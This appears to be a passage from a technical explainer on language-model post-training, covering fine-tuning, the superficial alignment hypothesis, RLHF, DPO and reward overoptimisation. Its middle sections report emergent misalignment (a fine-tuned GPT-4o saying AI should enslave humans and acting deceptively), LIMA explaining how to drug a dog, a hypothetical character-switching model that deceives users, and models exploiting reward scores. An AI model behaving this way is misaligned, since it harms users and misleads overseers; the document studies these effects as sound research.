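Two later papers also attribute the earlier results to how researchers set up the comparison. Ren and colleagues found that scores outside maths often fell early in fine-tuning and later rose above their starting point, so a short run makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. But the longer training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that reinforcement learning usually gets more data. In their tests, it used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one solution. When both methods used the same number of attempts, supervised fine-tuning did about as well on general reasoning, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better.

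The best mixture, though, took 90% of its solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning was largely copying what that training had found. The written-out reasoning in the Sokoban study also came from such a model. None of these three critiques relied on demonstrations written by people. They are good evidence that imitation can generalise when the data are varied and plentiful, but they don't establish that imitating chat answers written by human trainers will generalise too.

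Researchers agree more about forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach a small model maths, science and the use of software tools. When both methods had taught a new skill equally well, supervised fine-tuning had done more damage to the model's old skills. The amount of damage closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and retrained models on the new task. Reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting without penalties for wrong answers as with them, which suggests that it causes less forgetting because the model trains on its own text. In a toy image task, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model.

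Fine-tuning a model on narrow demonstrations can severely weaken its other abilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average fall of 33.2 percentage points in general abilities. After one model was fine-tuned on nutrition, the rate at which it followed an instruction to acknowledge questions that weren't about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by having the model generate new answers at the start of each epoch and fine-tuning it on the correct ones. Answers generated only once, before training began, were not enough. Human trainers can't easily supply such data, since they would have to write what the model was likely to say, and do it again after every epoch.

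## Do demonstrations teach something new or bring out what the model already has?

OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This is an early form of the popular view that pretraining supplies nearly everything and demonstrations only select from it. People who hold this view often don't distinguish between claims about style, knowledge and character. From the sourdough answer, a model could learn a style (reassuring the user first, then giving steps) and a fact (the smell is acetone). It could also become more like a person who answers plainly and warns about real dangers, which is a change in character. A few examples might be enough to change a model's style without teaching it any chemistry.

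### Eighty answers

OpenAI ran an early test of how little data could change a model. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote down the position the model should take on each. For example, it should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy beauty standards. They then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted categories in which the model had done badly, with questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?"

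They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. To check whether any well-written text would have the same effect, they also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. All the models answered new questions from the eight categories. The models trained on the 80 answers got lower scores from software that detects toxic language than the base models did, with the controls in between. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written what, also found that the models trained on the 80 answers came closer to the chosen positions. The largest model changed most, going from the highest toxicity score of any base model to the lowest of any fine-tuned one, and its accuracy on most standard tests stayed within 1% of the original.

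Eighty answers are too few to teach a model much about beauty or justice, so GPT-3 could presumably already write answers like these. But every test question came from the same eight categories as the training data and had the same question-and-answer format. When the researchers had the models complete sentences about social groups, the results were less consistent, and some of the smaller fine-tuned models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

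### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the general view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment (here, post-training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations. Most of these were not originally written for a chatbot. They included 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 stories from Reddit. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading chatbots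 of April 2023 on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer equally good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

Ties count in LIMA's favour here, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. These rivals also had different base models, so it is hard to say how much of any difference came from post-training. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because Zhou and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the same base model, using 52,000 machine-written examples. Raters tended to prefer LIMA. In further tests, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of a smaller LLaMA's answers on a six-point scale. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the grades, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised them by half a point.

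LIMA's training data contained only single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. When the researchers added 30 conversations and trained again, it failed on one of 46. Thirty examples seem very unlikely to teach a model from scratch how to refer back to an earlier message, so this result is good evidence that the model already had the ability.

Refusing harmful requests was harder to bring out. Only 13 of the training examples refused part or all of a request, and LIMA gave safe replies to six of ten malicious test prompts. It did worst when the bad intent was implicit. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to stop it barking at night, LIMA suggested an allergy drug and explained how to give it.

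### A prompt in place of training

If demonstrations only select a way of talking, a good prompt might have the same effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the preceding part of the answer, then checked how it ranked that token. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "Remember" and "cannot". Differences were largest near the start of an answer. Two other pairs of base and fine-tuned models gave similar results.

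The small share of changed tokens can understate how much chat training changes the answers. At each step, the base model was given the chat version's preceding words, and an answer that has started well is much easier to continue. An early word can also decide everything that follows. If someone asks how to drug a dog, a reply that starts with "Sorry" will be very different from one that starts with "Sure", even if a base model would have predicted nearly every later word.

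Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt for base models that contains general instructions and three sample exchanges. They restyled the sample answers to resemble ChatGPT's, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. In one exchange, the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money, but sympathises and suggests alternatives. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded them for safety. The table gives the average scores.

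| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The two stronger base models scored higher with three examples in the prompt than the versions their developers had post-trained. The judges were OpenAI's models, which may have favoured answers in ChatGPT's style, although they agreed with people in 87.8% of the comparisons the researchers checked. Three of the six qualities judged (clarity, depth and engagement) also depend heavily on presentation. In coding and maths, the base models with URIAL did much worse than OpenAI's models, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

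### Style without accuracy

A model that learns to sound like an expert can fool people who aren't experts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models mostly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so ChatGPT had written the demonstrations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

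The copies' accuracy didn't improve. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the fall may be due to format, since the test requires an exact short answer and the copy had learned to chat. But the copies also failed to improve at coding and on a broad test of academic subjects. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the copy gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

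The same base model reached 27 on Natural Questions after training on about 6,000 trivia questions with ChatGPT's answers. It may have learned new facts, or only how to retrieve the ones it had and state them briefly. Gudibande and colleagues favour the idea that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. Their criticism of cheap copies of ChatGPT therefore doesn't really contradict LIMA.

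Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged this idea more directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solved maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of school maths, the LIMA-trained copy got 14.7% right and the maths-trained copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA paper's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained copy's 0.24% of the time. A preference test that can so strongly favour the copy that is worse at maths is poor evidence of ability, and LIMA's main results came from preference tests.

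Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising, roughly following the formula P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor, though accuracy can't exceed 100%. Most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis holds for style and format at most, but they allow that the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had. Fine-tuning can also add facts from after a model's pretraining, but it risks making the model invent others.

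### How much has to be added?

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as already having an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the question with one that has a number for an answer:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The program contains, in compressed form, whatever somebody has to add to the model, such as a prompt, a set of training examples or a list of changes to its parameters. If a task would need a very long program without the model but a very short one with it, the model already contains most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible length exactly, so the researchers tried many methods and recorded the shortest programs they found.

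No base model in the study scored above 29.6% on GSM8K unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best score. After its developer post-trained it, programs longer than about a kilobyte made hardly any difference.

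Both sides can therefore be right about what they measured. Zhou and colleagues found that a little information often brings out good performance, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that getting the best performance can take far more. The byte count covers only the finished program, so a 545-byte program may still have taken a lot of data and computation to discover. The post-training data for both models also included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the difference post-training made.

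Evidence from inside the networks is mixed too. In *Represented but misread*, swapping a base model's internal representation of a text with a post-trained model's, from the middle of the network onward, did not change the resulting judgement. But in Gemma 3 and one version of Olmo 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer. The models still represented the text in much the same way but made less use of that representation.

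*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that demonstrations can make behaviours already within a model's reach more likely or, if they are good enough, bring new behaviours within reach. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. So the claim that fine-tuning adds no abilities is too strong as a general rule, even if it roughly describes the effect of fine-tuning on a thousand chat answers.

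### What sort of character would say this?

In PALMS, training on 80 answers changed the attitudes a model expressed on questions it hadn't trained on. Neither facts nor format quite explains this result. The persona selection model, Marks and colleagues' comparison of the assistant to a character in a story, offers an explanation.

In pretraining, a network learns to model many kinds of people, and the start of a conversation does not show which kind the assistant is. It might be careful, careless, sarcastic or malicious. A demonstration is evidence about this, because some characters are more likely than others to give that answer to that prompt. Training on the demonstration strengthens those characters and weakens the rest. The model then answers new prompts as the strengthened characters probably would.

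Suppose a user asks when the next train leaves, and the trainer writes: "I can't see live timetables, so check the operator's website." (The example and its numbers are invented.) Imagine only two possible characters, one candid about its limits and one that bluffs, which start out equally likely. The candid one would give such an answer 60% of the time and the bluffer 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

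P(candid | answer) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92

The candid character has gone from 50% to 92%, and it would also admit to not knowing tomorrow's weather, which the demonstration never mentioned.

Nothing in the loss refers to characters, and a network could also lower it by memorising one sentence about trains. Marks and colleagues think training is more likely to reuse the machinery the network already has for modelling people, because adjusting one character is a simple way to fit thousands of answers at once. They compare this with evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They consider a strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning only updates probabilities as in the example, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

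### Insecure code

A good test of the account is a case where training on one narrow habit changes seemingly unrelated behavior. Betley and colleagues found one in early 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chat model that had already been post-trained, to answer ordinary programming requests with code that had security holes. Outside programming, the resulting model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2025).

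*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* appeared in *Nature* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Nature Asia reports in its Japanese-language summary that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate might be different for other questions.

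The persona selection model explains this. A programmer who puts security holes into a stranger's code without saying so is probably malicious, reckless or playing a nasty joke. Training on such code strengthens characters of that kind, which also behave badly in other conversations.

The explanation also predicts that the user's request should matter. If the user has asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security, supplying it is just helpful. Betley and colleagues ran this control. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad misconduct did not appear when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational, or when the code was secure. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to bully, but learns to act if the praise is for playing a bully in the school play.

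This control is stronger evidence than the original result. The assistant writes essentially the same code in both versions, so if only the answers mattered, the damage should be the same. The full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Anyone who relies on erosion alone would have to explain why equally narrow training on requested code did no such harm.

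### Inoculation prompts

Developers can use the same effect deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction calling for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the test, the model answered in English, often still in capitals.

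They then tried it on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misconduct, although the model still learned to write insecure code. Unlike the classroom request, which gives the insecure code an innocent purpose, this instruction makes the malice explicit. The model seems to learn that the assistant behaves this way when told it is evil, without becoming worse by default.

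Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. This fits how the loss behaves, since training on an already probable answer changes the model little. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not errors did not help. In another experiment, they used an instruction that made sense only if the model had learned an invented association. It did not work until they had trained the model on that association.

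Some of their results don't fit a simple explanation based on malice. A model trained to state odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned to some extent, while one trained on popular tastes did not. The "evil" instruction reduced the effect here too. Perhaps the model associates eccentric answers with hostile or unreliable characters, but few people would have predicted this. Explaining the effects of training by what sort of character would say something is much less useful to a developer who can't predict which character the model will associate with it.

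Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour completely either. Tan and colleagues could still get broad misconduct from inoculated models with the prompt "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for broad misconduct and never appeared in training. They describe this as mysterious. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that another possible approach, training the model on documents about how the assistant behaves, did not prevent emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks.

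### Is the character all there is?

Some of the best evidence Marks and colleagues offer for their account comes from the networks' internal activity. They cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger in the misaligned versions and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying or suppressing this pattern made the misconduct more or less common, so the model was probably reusing something it had learned from stories and other text. But Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find patterns learned in pretraining easier to recognise than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

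Post-training creates some new patterns, though one cited study put them at under 1% of the total. It can also affect text outside the assistant's lines. In one experiment, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide its task, with a probability puzzle for heads and a plan to poison a city's water for tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances. The assistant's preferences had affected how the model continued the user's message, which would not be expected of a model that only simulates text.

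One rival view is that the network has aims of its own and only plays the assistant as a role. Its supporters often draw the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If they are right, studying the mask would reveal little about what the system might do in an unfamiliar situation. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the character and has no aims of its own. As evidence against the strong shoggoth view, Marks and colleagues point out that when post-trained models are given text that isn't a conversation, they usually continue it as a base model would, with no sign of a goal.

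They also describe a possibility in between, in which training builds a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever they come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though Bob honestly doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked. A developer who checked only whether the characters were honest would miss the deception.

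Training can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to draw on. Programs that started from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, with no examples of human play. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much larger amounts of post-training could give models abilities and aims that don't come from any character. Their impression is that during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, their account did not become noticeably worse at predicting how assistants behave, but they did not measure this.

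## How does a choice between two answers become a training signal?

Unlike a demonstration, a comparison gives the model no words to copy, so RLHF uses a reward model to turn raters' choices into scores. Researchers developed this method on simulated robots and video games before applying it to language.

### A backflip in an hour

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs on tasks where people can recognise good performance but not necessarily demonstrate it. One task was making a simulated robot do a backflip. Steering the robot's joints through a backflip is hard, and so is writing a formula that rewards a good one, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks better.

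To train a robot to do a backflip, a person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. One neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring the robot's behaviour. Reinforcement learning trained a second network, which controlled the robot, to get high scores, while the person kept comparing new clips. The robot learned the backflip from about an hour of feedback. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the programs did, because the first network scored the rest.

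Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2. They asked raters to choose the best of four continuations of a book passage because they had found that people struggled to give consistent numerical grades. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model's continuations more cheerful or more vividly descriptive, and raters preferred them to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

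Summaries were harder, and after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The instructions to raters penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues responded by collecting comparisons in large batches and checking raters' work more closely, until raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds.

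### From a choice to a score

The reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer, which produces a single numerical score instead of a probability for every token. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a model already trained on demonstrations. Raters never supply the scores, so training needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It says that the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a rater will prefer the first. If p is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r is the score:

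log(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B)

Solving for p gives:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference, written σ(r(A) − r(B)). Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

As with demonstrations, training then makes the recorded data more probable. Here the data are the raters' choices, so the loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

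L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Chosen answer's score minus rejected answer's | Predicted probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Suppose the reward model at first scores the sourdough answer that blames harmful bacteria at 1.5 and the short, correct answer at 0.5. The rater chose the correct one, so the difference is −1 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the correct answer's score and lowers the other's. When the correct answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and beyond a lead of 3 it can fall only slightly further.

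Training uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the trainers' demonstrations averaged zero.

A score difference reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, not how much better it is. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer an answer, the loss is lowest when its score is about 1 point higher than the other answer's, whatever their reasons. A trivial slip that every rater notices can therefore lower an answer's score more than a dangerous error that half of them miss.

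*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that name, describes a partial remedy. Raters also recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The loss then required a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger, which made the reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different answers. On Meta's helpfulness data, the final model predicted 80.7% of the choices that raters called significantly better, but only 54.7% of those where they saw almost no difference. Random guessing would get about 50%.

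The Bradley–Terry formula also implies that a rater will almost never choose an answer that is much worse than the other. Real people get distracted or press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that each choice was random.

### Four to nine answers at a time

Reading a prompt takes time, so it is efficient to have a rater judge several answers to it. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts with rankings would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

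These pairs are far from independent. If a rater ranks one answer last out of nine, that answer loses eight comparisons, perhaps all because of the same mistake. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer could affect up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same update and averaging their losses. A prompt with 36 pairs then counts no more than a prompt with 6. This also saves computation, because the network scores each answer once and reuses the score for every pair. The reward model no longer overfitted, and it was much better at predicting choices it had not trained on.

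### Reward minus a penalty

In the reinforcement learning step, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the assistant model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, which here means the language model. InstructGPT's training maximised this quantity:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

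In the first average, x is a prompt and y is an answer the model has just written. π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning began. In the second average, z is a passage of ordinary pretraining text. β and γ are numbers the researchers choose.

The term with β is the KL penalty. If an answer has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.3 from that answer's reward. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one.

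According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because raters judged only how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. Without it, InstructGPT did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues first tried a larger KL penalty, but this lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing in pretraining text worked better, although some of the declines remained.

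### Three answers

If γ is zero, the best possible policy has a simple formula. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is:

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The sum runs over all possible answers. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The denominators π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities. Call these π*. The expression then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when the two sets of probabilities match:

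π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In other words, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with invented starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and invented rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each starting probability by its multiplier gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to about 2.15. Dividing each product by this total gives the probabilities in the third column.

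| | Start | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (reward 0) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Answer B (reward 1) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Answer C (reward 2) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL divergence from start | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

With the stronger penalty, B is still the most probable answer even though C has the highest reward, because B started out three times as likely as C. Halving the penalty makes C clearly the most probable.

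An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, since zero times any multiplier is zero. Language models give nearly every string of tokens some tiny probability, but reinforcement learning has a similar limit in practice, because it can only reward answers that the model writes. If a model would produce a good answer once in a billion attempts, it will almost certainly never write that answer during training, which is one reason to start with demonstrations.

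Real training runs stop well short of the best policy. Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models. According to the formula, each extra point of reward would then multiply an answer's relative odds by more than 10⁴³, and the model would give almost the same top-scoring answer every time. Meta ran between 200 and 400 rounds of PPO and used prompts kept out of training to decide when to stop, so the length of training can matter as much as the penalty.

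Developers can also use the score without PPO. Up to the fourth of its five rounds of RLHF, Meta used a simpler method called rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta trained the model on that answer as if it were a demonstration. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data largely solved the problem.

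### Doing without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. Rearranged, it gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

In the last column of the table, C's probability is 6.6 times its starting value, and A's is 0.12 times its starting value. The logarithm of 6.6/0.12 is 4, and multiplying by β (0.5) gives 2, the difference between their rewards. The term β log Z is hard to calculate, but it cancels out because both answers are to the same prompt.

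Putting this difference into the preference loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

Developers can train the language model directly on this loss, without using a separate reward model or generating new answers during training. At first π and π₀ are the same, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order affect the parameters more. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty remains only through the comparison with π₀.

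On Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summaries over the users' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so this was only early evidence that DPO, the simpler method, could match the older PPO.

DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but they needn't reach the same result from limited data. The DPO loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. In its basic form, DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by an earlier model, while RLHF with PPO uses new answers written by the current model throughout training.

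### Better than the trainers can write

Some of Meta's researchers began the Llama 2 project preferring demonstrations, because a model can learn from hundreds of tokens in a written answer but gets at most one bit from a choice between two answers. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after a check of 180 examples showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the trainers'. It then put more effort into comparisons and collected 1,418,091 of them, more than fifty for every demonstration. It also used some of another 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets.

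*Llama 2* argues that trainers' writing skill limits demonstrations but not comparisons, because a rater can recognise a better answer than they could have written. Similarly, most people who can't paint well can still say which of two paintings they prefer. If the model occasionally writes something better than any trainer would, training on comparisons can make such answers more common.

Comparisons also supply the bad examples that demonstrations lack, and Meta found that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive versions.

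Comparisons cover the model's own mistakes, so they become less useful as the model changes. Meta collected comparisons of answers from its latest models every week, because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh comparisons improved summaries but not the simpler style tasks, and warned that chance differences between training runs might explain some of the gain.

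The evidence that money is better spent on comparisons than on demonstrations is weaker than these arguments imply. Meta did not report a test in which it spent the same amount on more demonstrations instead. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to run such a test for summaries but could not afford it.

### Too much of a good score

Higher scores are useful only as long as they mean better answers. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models to maximise the score to different degrees, then had people judge their summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less.

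Measuring this precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these judgements. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

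They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In each case the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the results well:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level twice as far out, at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

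Part of the explanation is selection. A score is partly quality and partly error, so the highest-scoring of a thousand answers is likely to have an error in its favour. With ordinary random errors, quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

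Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty made training level off earlier but didn't raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, so stopping early would have done as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

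Gathering new comparisons as the model changes should help more, because it adds the unfamiliar answers to the reward model's training data. Meta compared its reward models with one trained on public data and saw no sign that they diverged, possibly because it kept updating them. DPO can have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues suspected that a slight decline late in one of their own runs was an example of it, and later experiments found the same rise and fall in methods of this kind.

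Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

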